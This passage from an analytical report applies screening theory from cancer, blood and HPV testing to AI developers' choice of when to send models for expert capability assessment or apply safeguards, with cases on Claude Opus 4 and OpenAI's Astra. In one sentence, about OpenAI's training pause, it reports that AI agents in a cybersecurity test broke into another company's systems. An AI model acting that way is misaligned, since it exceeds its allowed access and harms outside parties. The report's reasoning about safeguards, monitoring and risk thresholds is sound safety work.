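where p is the prevalence. The first term on the right is the number of healthy people for each true case, and the second is how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem. Multiplying the odds of the condition before the test, p ÷ (1 − p), by the likelihood ratio gives the odds for a person with that score. Flagging that person pays if those odds exceed the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) were already telling doctors to choose cutoffs by health costs or financial costs, depending on which concerned them.

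At 1% prevalence, the first term is 99. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 9.9, and only a score of 4 qualifies. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the best cutoff is 2, and if it is 1,000 times as bad, the best cutoff is 1. So the right sensitivity for the same test in the same population could be anywhere from 50% to 96%, depending on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

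Researchers who would rather not decide how many false alarms a missed case is worth often use Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. They pick the cutoff where the index is highest, which in the example is 2. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that, although the index gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, it treats one missed case as equal to (1 − p) ÷ p false alarms, where p is the prevalence. The two errors count equally only when half the population has the condition. One missed case equals 99 false alarms at 1% prevalence, three at 25%, and a third of one at 75%.

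The index peaks where the likelihood ratio passes 1, so a tester who uses it flags everyone whose score makes the condition more likely than it was before the test, regardless of how much harm a miss would do. Smits points out that an oncologist using it for lung cancer would value a missed cancer differently in men and women, simply because the disease is more common in men.

Smits doesn't reject Youden's index altogether. For a health service looking for a rare disease, where a positive result only means seeing a doctor, the index's built-in weighting of misses against false alarms favours catching cases, which is roughly what the service wants. For flagship AI models, the index gives misses too little weight. If half of them have a dangerous capability, it treats a miss as no worse than a false alarm, and a developer using it would clear a model that still had a 40% chance of being dangerous.

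### When a false alarm costs only a second look

In a two-stage scheme, someone wrongly flagged by the first test gets the second-stage assessment and, if it correctly clears them, goes home without treatment. The false alarm therefore costs only as much as that assessment, which is usually far less than the cost of treating a healthy person.

Call that price c. Let q be the probability that a person or model has the target condition, given its first-stage score. Let s be the sensitivity of the second stage and L the loss avoided by finding a case. Referring the case costs c for certain. It finds a true case with probability q × s, and so saves q × s × L on average. Referral is worth it when the saving exceeds the price:

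q > c ÷ (s × L)

This is the classical rule with the costs filled in. A false positive costs c, and a false negative costs s × L − c, because the second stage would have saved L only if it caught the case, and the tester would have paid c for it either way.

Suppose, using invented figures, that expert assessment of an AI model costs $2 million and catches 80% of dangerous models, and that catching one avoids an average loss of $1 billion. The cutoff is then $2 million ÷ (80% × $1 billion), or 0.25%, so the developer should call in the experts for any model with more than a 1 in 400 chance of being dangerous. If scores on the 0 to 4 test meant the same for models as they did for people, this cutoff would exempt only models that scored 0 from expert assessment, whereas the cutoff chosen by Youden's index would also exempt those that scored 1.

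The rule can also be used to work out how much weight someone gives to a miss. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, report that a urologist would do no more than ten ultrasound examinations to find one prostate cancer, even if the examination were perfect. That amounts to a cutoff of 10%. A developer's safety staff could similarly say how many harmless models they would put through expert assessment to find one dangerous one. The invented figures imply an answer of 400.

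### Testing and treatment thresholds

The simple rule assumes that the second stage never raises a false alarm of its own. If it assumed only that such alarms do no harm, testing would be unnecessary, because safeguards on a harmless model would have no downside and the developer could put them on every model.

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer dealt with the fuller problem of a doctor who can do nothing, order a test, or treat without testing. They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should do nothing below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test only between the two. Neither is a capability threshold in the AI developers' sense, because both are probabilities of disease.

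If F is the cost of treating someone who doesn't have the condition and Sp2 is the specificity of the second stage, the two thresholds are

testing threshold = [c + (1 − Sp2) × F] ÷ [s × L + (1 − Sp2) × F]

test-treatment threshold = [Sp2 × F − c] ÷ [Sp2 × F + (1 − s) × L]

When the second stage has perfect specificity, the first formula shrinks to c ÷ (s × L).

Now suppose that the experts wrongly flag 10% of harmless models, and that needless safeguards on a harmless model cost $100 million in lost business. The testing threshold rises from 0.25% to 1.5%, and the test-treatment threshold is 30%. A developer with these costs should release a model whose chance of being dangerous is below 1.5%, send one between 1.5% and 30% to the experts, and put safeguards on anything above 30% without waiting for them. The experts miss a fifth of dangerous models, so a model that started at 30% would still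 have about a 9% chance of being dangerous after they cleared it.

The lower threshold can be high enough to rule out screening. For prostate cancer, Böttcher and Felder consider a case where the benefit of treating a sick man is 2.85 times the harm of treating a healthy one. Testing then makes sense only if the probability of cancer is between 12% and 63%. A 65-year-old German man has a 6.2% chance of developing the disease within ten years, so on these figures he should not take the test.

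Doctors sometimes set such thresholds by error rates alone. The European Society of Cardiology's 2013 guidelines recommended testing for stable coronary artery disease only when its probability was between 15% and 85%. The reasoning was that the tests are wrong about 15% of the time, so outside that range a doctor would make fewer mistakes by not testing. Böttcher and Felder object that this reasoning treats a missed case and a needless treatment as equally bad and ignores the cost of the tests.

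### Stool tests and colonoscopies

Bowel cancer screening shows what happens when a whole country changes its cutoff. The first-stage test, called the faecal immunochemical test (FIT), measures blood in a stool sample that people collect at home. People whose blood level is above the cutoff are offered a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and can remove growths before they become cancer.

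The Netherlands began its national programme in 2014 with a cutoff of 15 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of stool (µg/g). *Real-time monitoring of results during first year of Dutch colorectal cancer screening* (Toes-Zoutendijk, van Leerdam and colleagues, 2017) describes how participation and positive results exceeded the plans within months. The programme had expected 60% of people to take part and 6.4% of them to test positive, but 71% took part and, after adjustment for age, 10.6% tested positive. Erasmus MC (2014), the Rotterdam medical centre that helped to evaluate the programme, estimated that 64,000 colonoscopies would be needed that year instead of 28,000.

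The country had no spare colonoscopy capacity, and waiting times grew. Officials compared three remedies: raising the cutoff, postponing the invitations of some age groups, and leaving out the oldest. Raising the cutoff would still prevent the most deaths. This makes sense because a higher cutoff drops the people with the least blood in their samples, whereas leaving out an age group also drops people with a lot. Officials raised the cutoff to 47 µg/g in July 2014.

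The next table compares age-adjusted results for the two cutoffs. The last two rows come from *Incidence of Interval Colorectal Cancer After Negative Results* (Toes-Zoutendijk, Kooyker and colleagues, 2020), which identified the people with negative tests who developed cancer before their next invitation.

| | 15 µg/g | 47 µg/g |
|---|---|---|
| People testing positive | 10.6% | 6.7% |
| Colonoscopies that found cancer or an advanced adenoma (a high-risk growth) | 42.1% | 49.1% |
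| Cancers found per 1,000 people screened | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| Cancers that appeared before the next test, per 10,000 people cleared | 9.5 | 13.8 |
| Sensitivity for cancer | 90.5% | 82.9% |

Demand for colonoscopies fell by 37% and false positives by 48%, while the cancer detection rate fell by 23%. The two halves of the year covered different people, so a cleaner comparison applies the higher cutoff to those who took the test in the first half. The higher cutoff would have spared 6,433 of them a referral, 41% of the total, but missed 132 of the 911 cancers and 1,351 of the 4,319 advanced adenomas.

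These 6,433 people matter most for judging the cutoff because lowering it changed only their care. The published rates imply that about 5,100 of them had a colonoscopy and that roughly one colonoscopy in 39 found a cancer, compared with one in 14 among everyone referred at the lower cutoff. The average for everyone referred can make a cutoff look worthwhile even when referring the last people it adds is not.

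The people the Dutch stopped referring had about a 2.6% chance of cancer, slightly above the 2.2% cutoff that the simple rule gives with Böttcher and Felder's figures. They price a colonoscopy at $1,400, plus about $60 for the small risk of a fatal injury, and value the benefit of treating a bowel cancer at $75,000. They give colonoscopy a sensitivity of 88.7%. Referring these people was therefore just worthwhile when counting only cancer, and including advanced adenomas makes the case much stronger. The costs are not Dutch, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that the Dutch chose the new cutoff more because colonoscopies were in short supply than because unnecessary ones cause harm.

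The 2017 paper partly disputes that reading. It argues that capacity was not the only reason, because the original cutoff was producing more false positives than the programme had intended. But the intended balance included a colonoscopy within three weeks of a positive test, which also depends on capacity. *The second round of the Dutch colorectal cancer screening program* (Kooyker, Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues, 2020) gives the reason simply as referrals exceeding capacity.

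Kooyker and colleagues also found that the next test, two years later, caught some of what the higher cutoff had missed. Over both rounds, screening found cancer or an advanced adenoma in 45.6 per 1,000 people screened with the higher cutoff each time, compared with 52.6 per 1,000 screened with the lower one first. For cancer alone, the difference was small (6.9 against 7.5 per 1,000) and not statistically significant.

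### Britain's move in the other direction

The UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026) lists cutoffs of 120 µg/g for England and Northern Ireland and 80 µg/g for Scotland and Wales at the start of the year. England is lowering its cutoff to 80 µg/g in stages and should finish by March 2028. United Lincolnshire Hospitals' *Changes to bowel cancer screening home-testing to start in April 2026* (2026) places Lincolnshire in the first wave.

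According to NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (2026), the lower cutoff will raise referrals from about two in 100 people screened to three. The service expects to do 35% more screening colonoscopies and find about 600 more cancers early each year, an increase of 11%. The extra colonoscopies should therefore find cancer about a third as often as current ones. They should also find 2,000 more people with high-risk polyps. University of Sheffield researchers, whose modelling the Screening Committee cites, estimated that the lower cutoff would prevent 867 deaths a year after 25 years.

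England's old cutoff probably missed many cancers. Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues estimated from their Dutch data that sensitivity fell below 70% at cutoffs above 90 µg/g, and to 52% at 160 µg/g. They assumed that everyone with cancer whose result was below a given cutoff would have been diagnosed before the next test, which may make the higher cutoffs look worse than they are.

The Screening Committee recommended a more sensitive test in 2018, eight years before England began to lower its cutoff. Capacity probably explains much of the delay, since the committee says the gradual roll-out gives centres time to recruit staff. Eight services tried the lower cutoff first and found over 60 additional cancers and nearly 500 high-risk polyps.

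The same test has a far lower cutoff for people who already have symptoms. RCGP Learning, a training site for British family doctors, gives it as 10 µg/g. This fits the classical rule, because cancer is more common among people with symptoms, so weaker evidence is enough to justify a colonoscopy.

### When the second stage is full

The cost rule assumes that a tester can always buy another second-stage assessment at price c. When capacity is fixed, giving one person an assessment means that someone else goes without.

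*Evaluation of Triage Tests When Existing Test Capacity Is Constrained* (Bouttell and Hawkins, 2021) shows that this can reverse the choice of first-stage test. It compares a COVID-19 test that had 50% sensitivity and 95.9% specificity with a hypothetical test that had the two figures swapped. The next table scales the results at 5% prevalence, first to 1,000 available laboratory tests and then to 10,000 people with no limit on laboratory tests.

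| First-stage test | People covered by 1,000 laboratory tests | Cases found with them | Laboratory tests needed for 10,000 people | Cases missed among those 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 50% sensitivity, 95.9% specificity | 15,600 | 391 | 640 | 250 |
| 95.9% sensitivity, 50% specificity | 1,900 | 92 | 5,230 | 20 |

With only 1,000 laboratory tests available, the first-stage test that misses half of all cases leads to four times as many cases being found as the sensitive one. It sends few healthy people to the laboratory, so the same number of laboratory tests can serve a much larger population. When laboratory tests are plentiful, the sensitive test misses far fewer cases. Raising a first-stage test's cutoff has the same effect as replacing the sensitive test with the less sensitive one.

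The argument depends on having many more people to screen than the laboratory could otherwise test. An AI developer has no similar pool of extra models. It knows which models it plans to release, and skipping expert assessment for one of them helps only if the experts then assess a more suspicious model instead. If the experts can assess ten models a year, the developer should rank its models by their chance of being dangerous and send the top ten.

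The developer should also check how much the shortage of experts is costing. If the eleventh model on the list has a 5% chance of being dangerous, then under the invented figures and the simple rule, assessing it would cost $2 million and save an average of $40 million, so the developer should hire more experts. It can also postpone the release until the experts are free. The Dutch programme could not quickly expand its capacity, and people with undiagnosed cancer could not safely wait.

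### Over-including AI models

The Frontier Model Forum notes that AI developers may prefer to send too many models for further assessment, because missing a dangerous capability has worse consequences than extra testing. The cost rule follows the same reasoning, but the Forum gives no ratio between the two costs. The cutoff depends heavily on that ratio. In the invented example, it is 2.5% if L is $100 million and 0.025% if L is $10 billion.

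The term "over-including" is also slightly misleading. At a cutoff of 0.25%, experts would find nothing wrong with almost all the borderline models sent to them, and the developer would still have been right to send them. A long run of clean expert assessments wouldn't by itself show that the cutoff was too low, even if it looked wasteful.

L is hard to estimate, and for the worst dangers it may be very large. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even a 1% chance of preventing $100 billion in damage is worth $1 billion, the figure in the example.

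Estimating q is harder. A bowel screening programme can estimate the chance of cancer at each level of blood in the stool because hundreds of people at each level have had colonoscopies. No developer has tested enough dangerous models to draw an ROC curve, so developers can't tell whether a score of 60% on a virology quiz means a 0.1% or a 10% chance that a model is dangerous.

The Forum's advice partly avoids this problem by tying further testing to how close a model is to a level of concern. If a model is far below that level, a modest improvement over an older model need not trigger more testing, because the new model would still be well below the level even if the measurement error were large. Closer to the level, small gains on a benchmark may matter, and the scores become a less reliable guide. Many developers also decide in advance that a certain increase in performance, or a certain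 period of time, will trigger fuller testing however safe the model looks. A developer may also leave a safety buffer between the cutoff and the capability threshold.

Given these costs, the cost rule implies that a developer should send a flagship to experts, or go straight to safeguards, whatever it scores on the automated test. The developer doesn't need a precise value of q to decide this. In the earlier prevalence table, a case cleared by the 90% test fell below the 0.25% cutoff at 1% prevalence, but not at 20% or 50%. To clear a flagship that started with a 50% chance of being dangerous, an automated test would need a sensitivity of at least 99.75%, even if it never flagged a harmless model. A developer that knows of only a handful of dangerous models cannot show that its test is that sensitive.

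### A cutoff that every flagship exceeds

The cutoffs that this reasoning favours could be so low that nearly every frontier model exceeds them, as would happen with the example limits in METR's template. The first-stage test would then save almost no expert time. A book from the National Academies Press says that a test is useful only if its result could move the probability across the line between one decision and another. It describes an exercise test that leaves the probability of disease at 98% after an abnormal result and 76% after a normal one. Many doctors wouldn't use it for diagnosis, because they would do the same thing in either case.

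The objection is correct for flagship models. The automated scores may still help experts decide where to start, but they don't determine whether the experts are needed.

But developers also release many other models. Suppose a company releases four flagships and 36 smaller models or updates in a year. All four flagships and six of the others exceed the cutoff. At $2 million each, assessing those ten costs $20 million, compared with $80 million for all 40. The first-stage test saves $60 million, all of it on the smaller models and updates. Savings like this are realistic because the Forum's quick comparisons usually clear models well behind the frontier.

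A fixed cutoff is harder to defend for updates to a flagship model. If the original exceeded the cutoff, the updated version almost certainly will too, so every minor revision would go back to the experts. That would defeat OpenAI's aim of keeping up with frequent releases. Automated tests can save effort here only if the cutoff applies to how much the score has risen since experts last examined the model.

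The Forum calls a benchmark saturated when the best models score nearly full marks. A developer can correct a low cutoff by raising it, but a saturated benchmark needs harder questions, because if the last version scored 98%, no cutoff will reveal a large improvement in the next. The Forum reports that developers typically write harder versions or find new tasks when this happens. It also warns that a new ability, such as operating a computer, may need its own assessment even if the model's scores on older tests have fallen.

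The cost rule supports raising the cutoff if expert assessment has become more expensive or less sensitive, if a miss would do less harm, or if models near the old cutoff have turned out to be safer than the developer thought. Better models alone don't justify a higher cutoff, though a developer whose experts are overworked will be tempted to raise it so that the test separates its models again. Expert assessments can provide evidence that models near the old cutoff are safer than expected, but a great many are needed. At a cutoff of 0.25%, even a perfect assessment would have to clear about 1,200 independent borderline models in a row before the developer could be 95% confident that their chance of being dangerous was below the cutoff.

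## What a missed case costs, and when to act on the first test alone

The rule for choosing a cutoff represents the harm of a missed case as a single number, L, the loss that finding the case would have avoided. L depends on who suffers from the miss, whether a later test can still find the case in time, and whether a clean result leads anyone to take more risks. Cancer screening and blood donor screening differ on all three points, and AI releases resemble one more than the other.

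### A missed tumour

When screening misses a tumour, the harm falls mainly on the person who took the test. There is often still time to limit that harm, because the next round may find a slow-growing tumour while it is curable, and a person who notices symptoms can see a doctor before then. Petticrew, Sowden and colleagues found in *False-negative results in screening programmes* that misses happen even in well-run programmes and may delay the detection of breast and cervical cancer.

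A clean result can delay diagnosis further if it leads someone to ignore a lump. *Do negative screening test results cause false reassurance?* (Cooper, Harvie and French, 2017) reviews the research on this "certificate of health effect". The effect is hard to measure because nobody knows how soon the same person would have seen a doctor without the screening.

### A missed infection in donated blood

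If a blood service misses an infection, the harm falls on a patient who had no part in the test. The donor's next donation may reveal the infection, but by then somebody has received the blood.

Blood services publish an estimate of how often this happens, called the residual risk. Most of it comes from the window period, the days after infection when a donor's blood can infect others but the tests can't yet detect the virus. For donors who give regularly, the risk is roughly the rate of new infections multiplied by the length of the window. JPAC's *Estimated residual risk for HBV, HCV and HIV* (2025), from the advisory committee of the UK blood services, gives these figures for 2022 to 2024:

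| Virus | Window period | New infections per 100,000 regular donors a year | Infectious donations missed per million, all donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B | 30 days | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| HIV | 9 days | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Hepatitis C | 4 days | None found | Under 0.01 |

At 1.7 million donations a year, the UK misses up to two donations infectious with hepatitis B each year and one with HIV about every six years. Not every missed donation infects a patient. The estimates rest on very few cases. The HIV estimate doubled from the previous one, mainly because six regular donors became infected in 2024 instead of the usual two or three. In Australia, Lifeblood's *Transfusion-transmissible infection surveillance report* puts the risk of transmission below one in a million per unit of blood for each of five infections.

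The tests are less perfect than they look from these numbers. UK services found 195 donations with hepatitis B among nearly five million, or 39 per million. If they missed another 1.09 per million, about one infectious donation in 40 got through. The residual risk is tiny mainly because few donors are infected. In Australia, Lifeblood found that the infections were 12 to 187 times less common among first-time donors than in the general population, which it attributes partly to educating and selecting donors.

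Blood services act on a positive result before it is confirmed. The World Health Organization's *Screening Donated Blood for Transfusion-Transmissible Infections* (2009) gives two procedures. A laboratory with weak quality control should discard the donation after one positive test. A laboratory with stronger quality control should set the donation aside and repeat the same test twice. It may release the blood if both repeats are negative, but if either is positive, it should discard the blood and send a sample for confirmation.

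The confirmatory test is for the donor's benefit and for tracking infections. Under the UK rules in JPAC's *Reinstatement of blood donors*, staff flag the donor's record while a reference laboratory investigates. If the first result was a false positive, the donor can usually give blood again, but with a few exceptions the service still can't use the original donation. The service needs less proof to discard a donation than to tell a donor they have HIV, because discarding safe blood is a small loss and a false diagnosis is a serious harm.

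This policy wastes a lot of safe blood. UK services find one of the three viruses in about 60 donations per million. A hypothetical test with 99.9% specificity would also flag about 1,000 safe donations per million, so about 94% of the discarded blood would be safe. The policy is still worthwhile if donors can replace that blood.

### Hosted models and published weights

Some developers host a model on their own computers and let customers use it over the internet. Others publish their model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so that anyone can download and run it.

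| | Who suffers from a miss | Whether later testing helps | What follows a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer screening | The person tested | Often | The person may ignore symptoms |
| Blood donation | A patient | Too late for that patient | The blood goes to a patient |
| Hosted AI model | Mostly strangers | It can limit further harm | The developer applies weaker safeguards |
| Published weights | Mostly strangers | Hardly at all | Anyone can copy the model |

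With both kinds of release, as with blood donation, a missed case can harm others. The victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may never have used the model or agreed to any risk. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore set its cutoff too high. In the earlier invented example, where the loss L was $1 billion, a developer expecting to bear only a tenth of it would call in experts at a 2.5% chance of danger instead of 0.25%.

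Hosted models are more like cancer screening in one respect, because the developer can test again after release, add safeguards or withdraw access. These steps can't reverse an attack, but they can prevent the next one. Developers lose this control when they publish a model's weights. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a report on openly released models, points out that nobody can contain them after release and that others can retrain them to get round built-in safeguards.

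The cutoff can be much lower for a model meant for publication than for a hosted one. Suppose that a dangerous model would do $1 billion of harm in a year without safeguards, and that safeguards on a hosted model would prevent half of it. If experts find the danger before release, the hosted model does $500 million of harm. If they miss it and the developer notices after three months, the model does $250 million of harm before the safeguards go on and $375 million afterwards, so finding the danger early prevents $125 million of harm. A developer that finds the danger in a model it meant to publish can keep the weights private and prevent the whole $1 billion. With a $2 million assessment that catches 80% of dangerous models, the cutoff is 2% for the hosted model and 0.25% for the published one.

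The International AI Safety Report (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. A thief who copies a hosted model's weights can also publish them, so the comparison with cancer screening holds only as long as the developer keeps the weights secure.

According to the same report, the best openly released models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. The prospect that similar weights will soon be public is a weak reason to worry less about missing a danger in a hosted model, because a year is long enough to do great harm and defenders can use that time to repair their systems. It is an even weaker reason for a developer about to publish the first dangerous weights, since publishing them would end the delay.

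A negative result also matters more in AI testing than in cancer screening, because AI developers' policies tie the strength of safeguards directly to the result, while a patient may or may not become less careful after a negative test. For instance, OpenAI did not require monitoring for all of Astra's tool use until it decided that the model might be Critical in cybersecurity. A false negative would have left some of the model's work without that monitoring.

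### What a false alarm costs

False alarms in cervical screening can harm healthy people. The first-stage test looks for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer. Most infections clear up on their own, and the test doesn't show which ones will. Castañeda, Vermeulen and colleagues (2025), in *Molecular Testing as Triage in Cervical Cancer Screening*, list the resulting harms as needless examinations, overtreatment, anxiety and expense.

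Overdiagnosis means finding a disease that is really there but would never have harmed the patient, such as a tumour that grows so slowly that the patient dies of something else first. A good second-stage assessment corrects a false positive, but it confirms an overdiagnosed cancer, and the patient then has treatment that can only do harm. Concern about this and other harms of screening has grown. Prospect's *The dark side of early diagnosis* quotes a conference co-hosted by a Cancer Research UK centre as reporting an expert consensus that screening programmes "should be reconsidered".

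AI testing can overdiagnose too. A model may really have a dangerous capability that nobody would have misused, or that attackers could have found elsewhere. A perfect expert assessment would still confirm the capability, and the safeguards would cost money without preventing anything. Developers can reduce this error only by studying attackers as well as models.

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 gives an idea of the delays and computing power that precautions can involve. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, held back its largest planned training run for longer, and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Only part of this was due to the alarm about Astra. The two-week pause followed a separate incident in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company,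 Hugging Face.

Needless safeguards also burden customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, and it initially limited advanced cybersecurity use to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw sales to companies defending against cyberattacks as a critical source of revenue. Defenders who can't use the model may leave flaws unrepaired for attackers to find. So a false alarm, like a miss, can harm third parties, and F, the cost of needless safeguards in the threshold formulas, should include their losses.

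### Treating patients who may not return

The second stage helps only if people reach it. Castañeda and colleagues report that in the Netherlands, 10% to 20% of women who test positive for HPV on a sample they took at home don't come back for the next test. In some countries, far more don't return. WHO therefore supports screen-and-treat, which WHO (2013) describes as basing treatment on the screening test and giving it soon afterwards, ideally at once. The usual treatment freezes or heats the cervix to destroy abnormal tissue.

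Suppose 100 women with pre-cancer have tested positive for HPV, and the second test has 70% sensitivity. If 90% of them return for the second test, 63 get treatment, but if only 30% return, 21 do. Treating everyone who tests positive at the first visit reaches all 100, along with many women who don't need treatment.

Low attendance therefore lowers the test-treatment threshold, the probability above which a doctor should treat without testing further. If a share r of patients return and the second test's own price is small enough to ignore, the threshold becomes

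[1 − r × (1 − Sp2)] × F ÷ {[1 − r × (1 − Sp2)] × F + (1 − r × s) × L}

where s and Sp2 are the second test's sensitivity and specificity. Assume 70% and 80% for these, and suppose that treating a pre-cancer does 100 times as much good as a needless treatment does harm. The threshold is then 2.2% if 90% of women return and 1.2% if 30% do.

WHO (2026) similarly bases its advice on which type of HPV a woman carries and whether at least 60% of patients complete every later step. The second column below shows the chance that a woman already has severe pre-cancer or cancer.

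| HPV types | Chance of severe disease | If at least 60% return | If fewer return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18% | Treat | Treat |
| 18, 45 | 7% | Treat | Treat |
| 31, 33, 35, 52, 58 | 5% | Treat | Treat |
| 39, 51, 56, 59 | 1% | Give a second test | Treat, or leave untreated |

Doctors would treat about 100 women with the lowest-risk HPV types to reach one with severe disease, compared with five or six women with type 16. WHO accepts some overtreatment where attendance is poor because too many women who need treatment would not return for another test. It rates the certainty of the evidence as low because the evidence comes from computer modelling rather than from following women treated in these ways, and it says the 60% threshold is not exact.

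WHO still recommends a second test for women with HIV. According to Medical Xpress (2023), modelling suggested that a second test would cut treatments by 11% to 52% with little loss of benefit.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), before it had established that the model needed them. The safeguards are meant for models that could help people with limited resources make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy required them for any model that the company had not shown to be sufficiently far below that capability threshold.

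Anthropic had determined that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need ASL-3 safeguards. Opus 4 did clearly better on important tests, and Anthropic said in its full report that it therefore could not rule out the need for them. It released Opus 4 with the safeguards on, continued testing, and kept the option of removing them later.

The choice was reasonable partly because the safeguards were narrow. Automated filters blocked extended help with weapons but were not meant to block commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin. Anthropic expected the filters to need only moderate extra computing power, though it admitted they might block some legitimate questions. The security measures included more than 100 controls against theft of the model's weights.

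The cheaper the safeguards, the lower the chance of danger at which a developer should apply them without waiting for experts. In the earlier invented example, needless safeguards cost $100 million and the threshold was 30%. If they cost $10 million, the threshold falls to 3.3%. A company that says it cannot rule out a capability probably puts the chance above 3.3%.

Waiting might not have settled the question either. Anthropic (2026) later described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. For a developer, a second-stage result that arrives too late to guide the release is much like a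 patient's failure to return for the second test.

### Astra

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In response to the early warning of 7 August, OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and moved testing into isolated environments. It completed the second stage before release.

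The main reason not to wait is that such a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. The Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra had no part, happened during a test. A developer that delayed its precautions until the experts had finished would run the riskiest part of the assessment without those precautions. OpenAI's decision therefore resembles a blood service setting a donation aside, while Anthropic's is more like screen-and-treat.

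The condition for imposing a temporary hold is simpler than the one for permanent safeguards. A hold is worthwhile when the chance that the model is dangerous is above k ÷ h, where k is the weekly cost of the hold and h is the extra harm a dangerous model would do each week without it. With invented figures of $20 million for k and $400 million for h, the threshold is 5%. The hold can also be much stricter than anything a developer would accept permanently, provided the second stage is quick enough to end it soon.

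Confirming Astra's Critical rating took 25 days. The model scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried it might have seen the answers in training, so staff built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in browser software. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's previous model and used two flaws nobody had known about. In expert-led work, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model with stronger safeguards two days after confirming the rating.

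The hold was reasonable because, on 7 August, OpenAI had a serious warning and a way to find out within weeks whether it was right. The hold would have been just as reasonable if the experts had cleared the model instead of confirming the warning.

### Precaution and the incentive to measure

If developers put safeguards on every doubtful model, they have less reason to find out which models are dangerous. The threshold formulas support this objection. In the invented example, an expert assessment costs $2 million. If needless safeguards cost less than about $3 million, the assessment isn't worth buying at any probability of danger. Safeguards also tend to get cheaper with reuse, because the developer has already built the filters and trained the staff. A developer that applies the cost rule one model at a time could therefore end up buying almost no expert assessments.

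Without second-stage results, a developer can't learn whether its first-stage tests are any good, and it has little evidence to persuade others. Anthropic found that its precautions protected its own models, but that its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action by the rest of the industry. If no attack follows a release, nobody can tell whether the safeguards worked or the model was harmless.

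Both companies kept measuring after they acted, which counts against the strongest version of the objection. But both cases were new and attracted a lot of attention, so they don't show whether developers will still pay for a full assessment of the tenth model when it would lead to the same safeguards.

When doctors treat a woman on the first test alone, freezing or heating the cervix destroys the tissue, so the laboratory has nothing to examine and the doctor never learns whether she had a pre-cancer. Blood services avoid this problem by keeping a sample of the donation they discard and sending it for confirmation. AI developers can also confirm the first result after acting on it, because filters and access limits leave the model's underlying capability intact, and experts can test a version without them after release. The budget for this testing has to be separate from the release decision,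 since the result will often come too late to affect it.

The burden of proof also matters. WHO tells countries with no data on attendance to assume that it is poor, and so treat more women until they have measured it. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly required safeguards until the company could show that a model was far enough below the threshold. Such a rule rewards a developer for showing this, because it can then drop the safeguards. It doesn't reward measuring how far above the threshold a dangerous model is, unless a higher threshold brings heavier requirements, as with OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds.

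## Stopping early and testing in groups

Developers are less likely to skip a test if it requires few resources. In the earlier examples, the length of each test was fixed, but a tester can look at the results as they come in and stop once the answer is clear enough, or test several cases together. Statisticians worked out how to do both for factories, drug trials and blood tests.

### Double sampling of factory lots

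In the 1920s, H. F. Dodge and H. G. Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories studied how a buyer could accept or reject a batch of parts, called a lot, after inspecting only some of them. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), they wrote that their aim was to protect the buyer while spending as little as possible on inspection.

The buyer decides what share of defective parts would make a lot unacceptable. The consumer's risk is the chance that a lot this bad passes, and the producer's risk is the chance that a lot of the factory's normal quality fails. In screening terms, these are the false negative rate and the false alarm rate.

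In *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941), Dodge and Romig fixed the consumer's risk at 10% and looked for the plan that needed the least inspection. In one of their examples, a lot has 1,000 parts, the buyer's limit is 3% defective, and the factory's normal defect rate is 0.45%. If a sample contains too many defects, inspectors check the rest of the lot.

| Parts in the sample | Defects allowed | Producer's risk | Average parts inspected per lot |
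|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 125 | 1 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 250 | 4 | 0.6% | 255 |

The plan with the smallest sample is the most expensive, because more than a quarter of good lots fail and need full inspection. A very short first-stage test for AI models would have the same drawback. To keep its sensitivity high, the developer would have to set a low cutoff, which would send many harmless models to the experts.

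Double sampling saves inspection by allowing a third result between pass and fail. In one plan, inspectors accept the lot if the first sample has no more than one defect and check every part if the sample has more than seven. If there are two to seven defects, they draw a second sample and accept the lot if the two samples together have no more than seven. A lot at the buyer's limit, here 5% defective, has a 5.8% chance of passing on the first sample and a 4.2% chance of passing on the second, for a total consumer's risk of 10%.

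The first sample can be smaller than a single sample would need to be, and most good lots pass on it. Dodge and Romig put the usual saving at 10% to 50%, though the extra handling sometimes cancels it out. A current standard from the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2017), uses a simpler rule. The inspector accepts the lot if the first sample has no defects and rejects it if there are two or more. If there is exactly one, the inspector draws a second sample and accepts the lot only if that sample has no defects.

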